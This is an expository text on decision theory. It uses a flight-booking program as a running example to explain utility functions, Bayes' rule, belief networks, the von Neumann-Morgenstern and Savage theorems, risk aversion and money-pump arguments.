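# Decision theory for AI agents: utility functions, several attributes, influence diagrams and the value of information

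## What does an agent need to know before it can choose?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among actions whose results are uncertain. The agent making the choice may be a person, a company or a computer program. The theory's central proposal is that a sensible agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result of its actions, weights each utility by the probability of that result, and takes the action with the highest weighted average. People have long argued about whether agents should follow this rule. To apply it, an agent needs a list of actions it could take, a list of ways the world might turn out, some idea of how likely each of them is, and preferences among the results.

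### Actions, states and outcomes

Most of the vocabulary comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954) defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and a consequence as anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state, so an action and a state together determine the outcome.

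Savage illustrates this with a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide whether to use a sixth, which may be rotten, or throw it away.

| Action | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
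| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

A cook who knows the egg is good does best to break it into the bowl, and one who knows it is rotten does best to throw it in the bin. Breaking it into a saucer first is not the best action in either case, but many cooks would do it, and they would be right to if they had real doubts about the egg. So an agent cannot simply find the best action for each state and choose from among those actions.

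Savage considers two ways in which such a table might seem too crude. First, the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet. The table then needs four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg spoils an omelet. Second, the first decision may lead to another, since a cook with a ruined omelet still has to find breakfast. Each action in the table should then be a whole plan, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong", instead of just "break it into the bowl".

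Taken to its limit, the idea would require everyone to choose a single policy for the rest of their life, covering every contingency. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" and thinks people couldn't do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. People instead choose a small world and reason carefully within it, but Savage admits he has no general criteria for choosing one. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, advise asking whether an extra detail is likely to change the recommended decision, which is a much stricter test than whether it might be relevant. This helps, but only once someone has a rough model to test.

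### Two flights

A decision table has a row for each option and a column for each state, with the states defined so that exactly one is true. Bradley's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a trip across town. The bus costs a fare and arrives early in light traffic but late in heavy traffic, while walking is free and always gets the traveller there a little late.

The running example from here on is a slightly different trip, in which a booking program has to buy a plane ticket for a traveller. The direct flight is expensive and always on time. The connecting flight is cheap but arrives late if there is a disruption at the connection, to which the program assigns a probability of 0.5. Its choice of ticket doesn't affect that probability.

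| Action | No disruption (0.5) | Disruption (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | Dear, on time | Dear, on time |
| Connecting flight | Cheap, on time | Cheap, late |

The outcomes differ in two attributes, cost and punctuality. Each has two levels, which makes four conceivable outcomes: cheap and on time, cheap and late, expensive and on time, and expensive and late. Neither flight can lead to the last one, but it stays on the list because asking the traveller about it helps to reveal how their feelings about money and lateness combine.

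Suppose the traveller always prefers to pay less and to be on time, other things being equal. Cheap and on time is then the best outcome and expensive and late the worst, but these preferences don't determine the order of the other two. If the traveller prefers cheap and late to expensive and on time, the choice is easy, because the connecting flight is better in both columns. The choice is hard only if the traveller would pay more to avoid being late. In that case, ranking the outcomes is not enough. The connecting flight is equally likely to turn out better or worse than the direct flight, so the program has to know how much better and how much worse.

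### Lotteries, and the trouble with expected money

In decision theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. The connecting flight is a lottery that gives cheap and on time with probability 0.5 and cheap and late with probability 0.5. The direct flight is also a lottery, which gives expensive and on time with probability 1. Once the agent has probabilities for the states, every action becomes a lottery over outcomes. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988) write in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* that the decision maker "has a choice over lotteries".

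In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of a Latin paper from 1738, Daniel Bernoulli (1954) argues against comparing lotteries by expected money, which is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. In his example, a very poor man gets a lottery ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal chances. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thinks the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000. He also thinks a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. If both judgments are sound, no rule based only on the prizes and their probabilities can be right for everyone.

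Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of the money instead of the money itself. He supposed that a small gain brings utility in inverse proportion to the wealth its owner already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. For someone with other wealth *a*, the ticket is then worth √(*a*(*a* + 20,000)) − *a*. For a man with 100 other ducats, that is about 1,318 ducats, far less than an offer of 9,000. Under this rule, selling at 9,000 makes sense for any owner whose other wealth is below 40,500 ducats, and buying at 9,000 makes sense for anyone with more than 49,500. A poor owner and a rich buyer can therefore both benefit from trading at that price.

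The logarithm is a guess about how people in general value money, and Bernoulli himself gives an exception. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats but needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may well value that sum more than a poorer man would. The more modest claim that a prize's worth depends on who receives it still holds despite such exceptions.

Expected money fails more obviously for the booking program. The connecting flight is cheaper whether or not there is a disruption, so a program that minimised expected spending would always buy it, even if the traveller were certain to arrive late. The program also has to account for lateness, which has no set price.

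### Where the probabilities come from, and how they change

The 0.5 can be read as a frequency, meaning that something has disrupted half of all connections like this one. Savage points out that if probabilities belong only to repeatable events, it makes no sense to give one to a one-off proposition, and an agent with a single decision to make cannot calculate which action is the most promising. Savage instead treats a probability as a degree of belief that a particular agent holds given particular information, and Henrion and colleagues recommend this reading for computer systems. Under this reading, two reasonable agents may disagree about a probability. The choice of reading matters less where data are plentiful, because beliefs that follow the evidence will generally move towards the observed frequency.

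Beliefs follow the evidence by way of conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Writing the same joint probability in two ways gives Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

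P(H) is the prior, the belief before the evidence arrives, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the belief afterward. For the sixth egg, suppose that one egg in ten is rotten, and that nine in ten rotten eggs float in water, as does one in ten good eggs. The cook drops the egg in water and it floats. Among a hundred such eggs, ten are rotten, of which nine float, and ninety are good, of which nine also float. The posterior probability that this egg is rotten is therefore 9/18, or one half. The test is right nine times in ten, but the probability is only one half because rotten eggs are rare to begin with. Henrion and colleagues give a medical example, comparing mononucleosis, which is fairly common, with Hodgkin's disease, which is rare. The two can look alike in a lymph node biopsy, and a diagnosis that ignores how common each is can be badly wrong.

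The number of probabilities needed to describe a problem grows quickly with the number of uncertain quantities, and a Bayesian network, also called a belief network, can keep it small. The network is a graph in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows, which never form a loop, run into each node from its "parents". Each node has a table of its probabilities given its parents, and the product of all these tables is the probability of any complete state of affairs. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, describes a visitor who starts sneezing at a friend's house and fears a cold, then notices scratches on the furniture that could be from a cat. Arrows run from the cat to the scratches and to the visitor's allergy, and from both the allergy and the cold to the sneezing. If each of these five things is simply present or absent, a full list of probabilities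 needs 31 separate numbers, while the network needs 10. The network also yields the correct inference that the scratches make a cold less likely, because they make a cat more likely and a cat would explain the sneezing.

An influence diagram saves work by leaving out arrows, and each missing arrow is a claim that one thing has no direct bearing on another. A false claim can be expensive. Shachter recalls that the accepted model of bidding for contracts long assumed, wrongly, that a firm that knows its own bid can learn nothing more about the contract's value from its rivals' bids. Rivals' bids are informative because the firm that wins is likely to be the one that overestimated. Analysts found the mistake in 1971, after it had cost oil companies many millions of dollars on leases along the Gulf Coast.

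### A short history

Bernoulli set out to solve a puzzle about a coin game. Its expected winnings are infinite, yet his cousin Nicolas observed that any reasonable man would gladly sell his chance to play for twenty ducats. Economists did not accept Bernoulli's solution for two centuries. Zappia (2026), in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*, recounts that William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall agreed that extra money matters less to the rich but rejected averaging utilities, because they saw no way to separate the pleasure of gambling from the worth of the prizes. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities together from choices alone. His essay was published in 1931, after his death, and economists neglected it for some twenty years. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern meanwhile gave axioms under which an agent behaves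 as if it maximised expected utility, taking the probabilities as known, and in 1954 Savage extended the result to personal probabilities. During the 1960s and 1970s Howard Raiffa, Ronald Howard, Ralph Keeney and others turned the theory into a profession, decision analysis, with methods for questioning clients about their beliefs and wants.

Artificial intelligence researchers adopted these tools early, abandoned them and later returned to them. Some of the first diagnostic programs used Bayes' rule and did well. According to Henrion and colleagues, one for acute abdominal pain averaged over 90 percent correct in the early 1970s, compared with 65 to 80 percent for expert physicians. But the programs assumed that a patient has only one disease and that symptoms are independent once the disease is known. Researchers found these assumptions too restrictive and moved to systems of if-then rules.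 The best known, MYCIN, advised on bacterial infections and attached a "certainty factor" to each rule. It needed no prior probabilities, so in effect it treated every infection as equally common. By 1988, Horvitz, Breese and Henrion reported a revival of interest in decision theory in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*. Bayesian networks contributed much to this revival, as did influence diagrams, which add decisions and preferences to such networks.

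### Describing, advising, designing

People use decision theory for different purposes, and judging one use by the standards of another causes much confusion. An economist may use it to describe how people choose. In that case the test is whether its predictions hold, and often they fail. Bell and colleagues report an experiment that asked patients, students and physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. When the results were stated as deaths, 61 percent preferred the second treatment, compared with 37 percent when the same results were stated as survivors. No theory in which people respond only to outcomes and probabilities can explain this difference.

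The theory may still give good advice. An adviser can treat it as a standard of consistency and help a client to meet it, much as a calculator makes up for poor mental arithmetic. Bell and colleagues call this prescriptive use and distinguish it from the normative question of what an ideally rational agent would do. Suppose a client cannot decide between A and C. The adviser may invent an option B for which the client readily says that A is better than B and B is better than C, and most people will then accept that A is better than C. The danger is that a different invented option might have led the same client to the opposite answer. Bell and colleagues also doubt that people already have fully formed utilities in their heads, and think that adviser and client have to build them bit by bit. They concede that they cannot point to a controlled comparison showing whether people who used the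 method ended up better off than people who did not, and that favourable laboratory results will not convince a sceptic.

The third use is to build the agent. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI research as an attempt to construct a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. Here the theory is a specification, so people's failure to follow it doesn't count against it. If a program switched treatments when the wording changed from deaths to survivors, its designer would treat this as a defect to fix. But the designer still depends on the other two uses to get the program's preferences, either by watching what travellers do or by asking them what they want. A booking program can be consistent and still buy the wrong ticket if it gives lateness less weight than the traveller does.

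## When can preferences be written as a utility function?

A booking program can represent a traveller's preferences as numbers only if those preferences meet some conditions. The conditions are fairly weak if the program only has to rank outcomes that are certain, but averaging the numbers over lotteries requires further conditions. Most of the argument about utility concerns these further conditions.

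### Ranking sure outcomes

The notation x ≽ y means that an agent finds outcome x at least as good as outcome y. If x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, the agent strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y). If x ≽ y and y ≽ x, the agent is indifferent between them (x ∼ y). An ordinal value function v gives each outcome a number so that v(x) ≥ v(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

Preferences can be written as a utility function only if they are complete, so that x ≽ y or y ≽ x for any two outcomes, and transitive, so that x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. Both properties are necessary because the ordering of numbers has them. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves that they are also enough when the outcomes are countable, meaning that they can be put in a list, even an endless one.

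The proof assigns numbers to the outcomes one at a time, in any order. The first outcome gets 0. After that, the m-th outcome gets m if it is better than all the earlier ones and −m if it is worse than all of them. If it ties with an earlier outcome, it gets the same number. Otherwise, it gets a fraction between the numbers of the nearest earlier outcomes above and below it. There is always a fraction between two different numbers, so the earlier numbers never have to change.

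Suppose the traveller likes cheap and on time best, then expensive and on time, then cheap and late, then expensive and late. The numbers depend on the order in which the program takes the outcomes:

| Outcome | Program starts with cheap and late, then expensive and on time | Program starts with expensive and on time, then cheap and late |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and on time (taken third) | 3 | 3 |
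| Expensive and on time | 2 | 0 |
| Cheap and late | 0 | −2 |
| Expensive and late (taken fourth) | −4 | −4 |

Both columns are correct ordinal value functions. So is any other set of numbers in the same order, because an increasing transformation, such as cubing every value, doesn't change the ranking. But a program that averaged these numbers would buy a different ticket depending on the order in which it took the outcomes. In the first column, the connecting flight, with its even chance of disruption, averages 1.5 and the direct flight gets 2, so the program would buy the direct flight. In the second, the connecting flight averages 0.5 and the direct flight gets 0, so it would buy the connecting flight.

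People may not even be able to rank all the outcomes. Fishburn imagines someone who thinks $1,000 is about the right sum to allocate to a project. This person prefers $955 to $950 but has no clear preference between either sum and $1,080. If having no preference counts as indifference, a value function would have to give $950 and $955 the same number as $1,080, yet give $955 a higher number than $950, which is impossible. Fishburn shows that if strict preferences are transitive and the outcomes are countable, some function still gives every preferred outcome a higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference.

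### What Debreu adds for a continuum

When attributes such as money and time vary continuously, complete and transitive preferences may have no value function. The standard counterexample is a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. A traveller has such preferences if they always prefer the shorter delay, however small the difference, and compare fares only to break ties.

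Suppose this traveller had a value function. For each possible delay, a $100 fare would have a higher value than a $900 fare, leaving an interval between the two values. The intervals for different delays could not overlap, since the traveller prefers any outcome with a shorter delay to any with a longer one. We could therefore pick a different fraction from each interval. But all the fractions can be put in a list, while the possible delays, treated as real numbers, cannot, so there are too few fractions and the value function cannot exist.

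In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a continuity condition removes the difficulty. Preferences are continuous if, whenever a sequence of outcomes approaches x and each of them is at least as good as y, x is also at least as good as y, and the same holds for "at least as bad". The lexicographic traveller violates this condition because they prefer a $900 ticket with any delay under an hour to a $100 ticket with a delay of exactly an hour. If both delays are exactly an hour, they prefer the $100 ticket. Debreu showed that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over quantities such as money and time have a continuous value function. In Fishburn's example of a shopper on a fixed budget, continuity guarantees that a best purchase exists, because a continuous function reaches a maximum over the purchases the shopper can afford.

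Continuity is sufficient for a value function but not necessary. The exact requirement, apart from completeness and transitivity, is that there is a countable set of outcomes such that, whenever one outcome is preferred to another, some member of the set ranks between them or ties with one of them. Fishburn says that this condition has no "simple, intuitive interpretation". A program can often satisfy it by rounding. If fares come in whole cents below $10,000 and delays in whole minutes, then even the lexicographic traveller has a value function: −(delay in minutes) − (fare in dollars)/10,000. Another option is to assign each outcome a vector, an ordered string of numbers, instead of a single number. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, shows that vectors compared in dictionary order can represent any complete and transitive ordering.

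### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

To get numbers worth averaging, the program needs the traveller's preferences among lotteries as well as among sure outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, we can write a lottery p as a list of probabilities. The mixture αp + (1 − α)q means playing lottery p with probability α and lottery q otherwise. For example, *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) mixes (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weights 0.6 and 0.4 to get (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

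Modern authors usually state von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as four:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | p ≽ q or q ≽ p | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r | The comparisons form a ranking |
| Continuity | If p ≻ q ≻ r, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 | A small enough chance of something worse doesn't spoil a better lottery, and a small enough chance of something better doesn't rescue a worse one |
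| Independence | For 0 < α < 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r | Mixing the same third lottery into both doesn't change which one the agent prefers |

Continuity here is about probabilities, so it can apply even to four outcomes with nothing between them. A traveller would violate it if no amount of money saved could persuade them to accept even a tiny chance of being late.

To illustrate independence, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a strike will ground every plane, in which case the traveller gets a refund whichever ticket the program bought. Buying the direct ticket is now a mixture of the original direct option, with weight 0.8, and a refund, with weight 0.2. The connecting ticket changes in the same way. Under the independence axiom, a traveller who preferred the direct flight before hearing about the strike still prefers it. The argument for the axiom is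 that the traveller never gets both the flight and the refund, so the refund should not affect which flight they prefer. Sugar, by contrast, can change how much someone wants tea because they consume the two together. Independence is nonetheless the most disputed of the four axioms.

Writing a mixture of lotteries as a single list of probabilities also assumes that the agent is indifferent between a two-stage gamble and a one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw doesn't fit the theory unless the suspense is counted as part of the outcome. This is how the axioms deal with the pleasure of gambling that troubled Jevons and Marshall.

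### Why the axioms lead to expected utility

Let b be the best outcome and w the worst, with b ≻ w. (If the agent is indifferent between them, it is indifferent among all lotteries, and assigning every outcome a utility of 0 represents its preferences.) Let g(π) be the gamble that gives b with probability π and w otherwise.

The first step of the proof is to show that g(π) gets better as π increases. By independence, g(π) is better than w for any π above 0. For any smaller probability ρ, g(ρ) is equivalent to playing g(π) with probability ρ/π and getting w otherwise. Switching from g(π) to g(ρ) therefore replaces some of the chance of playing g(π) with w, and by independence that is worse.

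Continuity then gives each outcome x a probability of its own. As π falls from 1 to 0, the gamble goes from being at least as good as x to being no better than x. At the boundary, the gamble can't be strictly better than x, because continuity would then allow a slightly lower π at which it was still better. Similarly, it can't be strictly worse, because a slightly higher π would still leave it worse. By completeness the agent must be indifferent there, and since a higher π is always better, this happens at only one value of π. That value is u(x), which is 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst.

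Finally, take any lottery that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. By independence, the agent does not mind if someone replaces x₁ with the gamble g(u(x₁)), which is exactly as good, and then does the same for x₂ and the others. After all the replacements, only b and w can occur, and the overall probability of b is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, every lottery is exactly as good as a gamble between those two outcomes in which the chance of the best is the lottery's expected utility. A higher chance of the best outcome is better, so the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. On this scale utilities are themselves probabilities, which is why it makes sense to average them.

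It is easier to prove the converse, that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Independence holds because the common part r adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancels.

Li has written the theorem in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, though not whether the axioms are the right ones. Unlike the continuity axiom in the table, his applies whenever p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, so q may be p itself. In that case it requires some mixture of p with the worse lottery r to be better than p, while independence makes every such mixture worse. Only an agent that is indifferent among all lotteries can satisfy both. If the axiom applies only when p ≻ q ≻ r, the conflict disappears and the argument above works.

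The theorem shows that outcomes can be given numbers whose average ranks the options as the agent does. It doesn't imply that the agent calculates these numbers or feels them as pleasure. Saying that the traveller prefers the direct flight because it has more utility is circular, since we gave it more utility because the traveller prefers it.

### Measuring the traveller's utilities

The middle step of the proof can also be used to measure utility, a method called the standard gamble. In the flight example, the program assigns a utility of 1 to a cheap, on-time flight and 0 to an expensive, late one, then asks about the other two outcomes.

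It begins with expensive and on time. Would the traveller rather have that for sure, or a 50 percent chance of cheap and on time and otherwise expensive and late? The traveller takes the sure thing. With a 90 percent chance of the best outcome, the traveller takes the gamble. The program narrows the range until, at 70 percent, the traveller has no preference. It then does the same for cheap and late, and the traveller is indifferent at 20 percent. (People often give unreliable answers to such questions, but suppose that these are accurate.)

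| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Cheap and on time | 1 |
| Expensive and on time | 0.7 |
| Cheap and late | 0.2 |
| Expensive and late | 0 |

The direct flight has a utility of 0.7. The connecting flight has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the program should buy the direct flight. This result depends on the chance of a disruption, d. The connecting flight's expected utility is 1 − 0.8d, which is higher than the direct flight's 0.7 only when d is below 0.375.

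The program could check the answers by asking the traveller to choose between the two flights directly. If the traveller picked the connecting flight, the program would have to reject one of the earlier answers, the new one, or the assumption that this traveller satisfies the axioms.

### How much the numbers mean

Zero and one were convenient endpoints, and the program could have picked others. Suppose another utility function v also represents the traveller's preferences among lotteries. Each outcome x is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome b with probability u(x) and the worst outcome w otherwise, so it must have the same expected utility under v as that gamble:

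v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w) = v(w) + [v(b) − v(w)]u(x).

So v is u multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, which is called a positive affine transformation. Any such transformation of u also works, because it changes every lottery's expected utility in the same way. Utility is therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation. This is much more restrictive than the rule for an ordinal value function, which allows any increasing transformation. Squaring the traveller's utilities gives 0, 0.04, 0.49 and 1, which is still a valid ordinal value function because the four outcomes keep their ranking. But it is no longer a utility function for this traveller, because the connecting flight now averages 0.52, which is higher than the direct flight's 0.49.

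Ratios of utilities have no meaning, just as ratios of Celsius temperatures have none. A temperature of 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Similarly, utilities of 0.7 for the expensive, on-time outcome and 0.2 for the cheap, late one don't make the first three and a half times as good. Adding 1 to every utility lowers the ratio to about 1.4 without changing what the traveller would choose.

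Ratios of differences in utility do have a meaning. Utility rises by 0.5 from cheap and late to expensive and on time, and by another 0.3 from there to cheap and on time. The ratio of these differences, 5 to 3, stays the same under any change of scale. It equals the odds against a disruption at which the traveller finds the two flights equally good.

Comparisons of utility between people fail for the same reason as ratios of utilities. Suppose that two travellers want the last seat on a direct flight, and whoever misses out must take the connecting one. The first has utilities of 0.7 for the direct flight and 0.6 for the connecting one, and the second has 0.9 and 0.85. The total utility is higher if the first traveller gets the seat (1.55 against 1.5). But the second traveller's choices are just as consistent with utilities of 9 and 8.5, and then the total is higher if the second traveller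 gets it (9.6 against 9.2). Requiring everybody's scale to run from 0 to 1 may be a fair convention, but it doesn't follow from the two travellers' choices. A program that serves several people needs some further principle for weighing their interests.

### Risk aversion

When outcomes are sums of money, utility also describes an agent's attitude to risk. An agent is risk averse if it would rather have a lottery's expected value for sure than play the lottery. This happens when the graph of utility against money bends downward, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Such an agent values an even chance of $1,000 or nothing at less than $500, because the first $500 adds more utility than the second. If the graph bends upward, the agent seeks risk, and if it is straight, the agent cares only about expected money.

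The certainty equivalent measures this in dollars. It is the sure amount that has the same utility as the lottery. The expected value minus the certainty equivalent is the risk premium, the amount the agent would give up on average to avoid the risk.

A convenient function for such calculations is

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/R),

where R, the risk tolerance, is itself a sum of money. Take R = $1,000 and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. The utility of $1,000 is 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.632, and the utility of nothing is 0, so the lottery's expected utility is about 0.316. To find the certainty equivalent, solve 1 − exp(−x/1,000) = 0.316, which gives x = −1,000 × ln(0.684), or about $380. The risk premium is $120.

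To compare risk aversion at different levels of wealth, one needs a measure of how sharply the graph bends. The second derivative u″ won't do by itself, because doubling every utility would double it without changing any choices. Dividing by the first derivative solves this, and the result is the Arrow–Pratt measure, which bears the names of the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt:

A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

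The Arrow–Pratt measure A(x) is also roughly proportional to the most an agent would pay to avoid a small risk. Suppose an agent with wealth x faces a small risk with mean zero and variance s², and would pay a premium of at most m to avoid it. Paying m reduces utility by about m × u′(x), and bearing the risk reduces expected utility by about −½s² × u″(x). Setting the two equal gives m ≈ ½s²A(x).

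For the exponential function, A(x) is 1/R at every level of wealth. In the example the standard deviation is $500, so the approximation gives a premium of 250,000/2,000 = $125, close to the exact $120 even though the risk is not small. Constant risk aversion means that an agent's existing wealth makes no difference to how it values a gamble. Adding $5,000 to both prizes raises the certainty equivalent by exactly $5,000. For Bernoulli's logarithm, the Arrow–Pratt measure is 1/x, so the rich are less averse to a given risk than the poor. With logarithmic utility, the same even chance of $1,000 is worth about $414 to someone with $1,000 of other wealth and about $488 to someone with $10,000.

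R is roughly the largest sum for which a person would accept an even chance of winning that sum or losing half of it. With R = $1,000, an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $500 has a certainty equivalent of about −$8, which is close to zero. The exponential function is much less plausible for stakes far above R. An even chance of a million dollars or nothing would be worth only $693 to this agent, and no larger prize would raise that figure noticeably. Few people would sell the chance for so little, so anyone using the function should choose R with the size of the actual stakes in mind.

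The curve reflects both how much an extra dollar is worth to someone and how much that person dislikes uncertainty itself. Choices among lotteries don't show how much each contributes. The traveller's four utilities came from gambles, so they already include any dislike of risk. If the program lowered the connecting flight's 0.6 because it is the risky option, it would count that dislike twice.

### Getting the probabilities from preferences too

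The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, so it suits what economists call choice under risk. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, describes this as choice where the decision maker knows the probabilities or can suitably act as if she did. A program with years of records on a connection is roughly in that position, but a traveller wondering whether a new airline will survive until August is not, so she has to choose under uncertainty.

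Savage's theorem covers this second case. Savage starts with preferences among acts and assumes that these preferences are complete and transitive. His best-known further assumption is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same results unless some event occurs, the choice between them depends only on their results if it does occur. Suppose two airlines sell connecting flights at the same price and both arrive on time unless there is a disruption. A traveller choosing between them should compare only what each airline does in a disruption.

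Savage also assumes that the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state, and that the agent's choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. These two assumptions make it possible to infer the agent's beliefs from its bets. If the traveller prefers a bet that pays $100 if there is a disruption to one that pays $100 if there isn't, and would make the same choice if the prize were $10 or $1,000, then the traveller considers a disruption more likely than no disruption.

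To turn such comparisons into numbers, Savage assumes that one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the outcome in any one of them would not reverse a given strict preference. For example, ten tosses of a coin that the traveller considers fair have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the traveller would rather bet on a disruption than on a set of 511 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 513 than on a disruption, then the traveller's probability of a disruption is between 0.499 and 0.501. More tosses would narrow this range.

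Savage also assumes that the agent is not indifferent among all acts, and he adds a technical condition for acts with infinitely many outcomes. From all these assumptions, he derives exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique up to a positive affine transformation. The agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility, calculated from these two functions. But Savage's small events require infinitely many states, so the theorem does not apply to the flight example's two-state table as it stands. His agent also has to rank every conceivable act, including impossible ones, such as an act in the omelet example that produces a six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten.

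Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter route in 1963 by assuming some known probabilities at the start. As Bastianello and Vergopoulos explain in *About Subjective Probability* (2023), the method uses two kinds of gamble. A roulette lottery has known probabilities. A horse lottery depends on something without agreed probabilities, such as a race, and its prize for each result is a ticket in a roulette lottery. Anscombe and Aumann use roulette lotteries to measure beliefs about the race, much as the standard gamble uses known chances to measure utilities.

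Suppose the traveller can choose between a bet that pays $100 if there is a disruption and a roulette wheel bet that pays $100 with probability p. The traveller's probability of a disruption is, by definition, the p that makes the two bets equally attractive. If that p is 0.5, the program can use 0.5 as the probability of a disruption without consulting any records.

Anscombe and Aumann assume that the agent already maximises expected utility both when choosing among roulette lotteries over ordinary prizes and when choosing among roulette lotteries whose prizes are horse lotteries. They add two axioms to connect these two kinds of choice. The first is that improving the prize for one result of the race never makes a horse lottery worse, and the second is that the agent doesn't care whether the wheel spins before or after the race.

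The second of these axioms helps explain why the resulting numbers behave like probabilities. Suppose a wheel picks one of four horses in a race, with equal chances, and the agent wins a prize if that horse wins. If the prize has utility 1 and no prize has utility 0, the gamble's expected utility is a quarter of the sum of the agent's probabilities for the four horses. If the race is run before the wheel is spun, the wheel has a one in four chance of picking the winner, whichever horse that is, so the gamble is worth a quarter. The axiom says the order makes no difference to the agent, so the two values must be equal and the four probabilities must add up to 1.

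Most authors now use a version that Fishburn developed. It has finitely many states and five axioms: completeness and transitivity (counted as one), continuity, independence, a rule that an act is at least as good as another overall if its result is at least as good in every state, and a requirement that the agent is not indifferent to everything. As in Savage's theorem, the probabilities are unique and the utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation. Fishburn notes that Savage takes no probabilities as given but has to restrict the states in ways this approach doesn't. In practice, taking some probabilities as given seems better, because coins and random number generators are much easier to find than an infinitely divisible set of states.

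Deriving only the probabilities requires still weaker assumptions. Bastianello and Vergopoulos consider bets with just two prizes and pair the uncertain states with a separate random device, such as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Two axioms, which treat the device as independent of the uncertain states, are enough to produce a probability for every event. Bastianello and Vergopoulos suggest that experimenters could use this to measure people's beliefs without measuring their utilities first.

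All these methods assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, the probabilities are not unique. Suppose a traveller thinks a disruption has a probability of one half. If we change that to two thirds, and multiply all utilities by 3/4 when there is a disruption and by 3/2 when there isn't, the products of probability and utility stay the same, so both descriptions imply the same choices among acts. The assumption can fail in practice. Being late may matter less in a disruption that has made the news, because the people waiting will understand. A designer can usually repair the model by describing outcomes more fully, with "late, with a good excuse" and "late, without one" as separate entries.

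Philosophers also disagree about whether the derived numbers describe what the agent really believes and wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, critics such as Lyle Zynda have pointed out that an agent could satisfy Savage's axioms while having quite different beliefs and desires, and that another formula might match the same choices and fit the agent's psychology better. The notes still favour the view that the numbers describe the agent's real beliefs and desires, because these best explain why the choices fit the formula so well. That inference is reasonable for a traveller whose choices are consistent across many kinds of decision, but a program that has seen only a handful of bookings has much less evidence for it.

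## Must a rational agent maximise expected utility?

The representation theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, but they give no reason to satisfy the axioms. The most common argument for satisfying them is that an agent can otherwise end up paying for something it could have had for free.

### Transitivity and the money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who could have any of three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; or C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth giving up $500, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for the higher rank. The academic starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third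 $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

This pump works only on someone who decides on each offer without considering later ones. Suppose the academic knows about all three offers, and that refusing one ends the trading. They would accept the third, so accepting the second means ending up with A at a cost of $60. Refusing it means keeping C at a cost of $20, which they prefer. They therefore buy C, which they wanted more than A, and stop.

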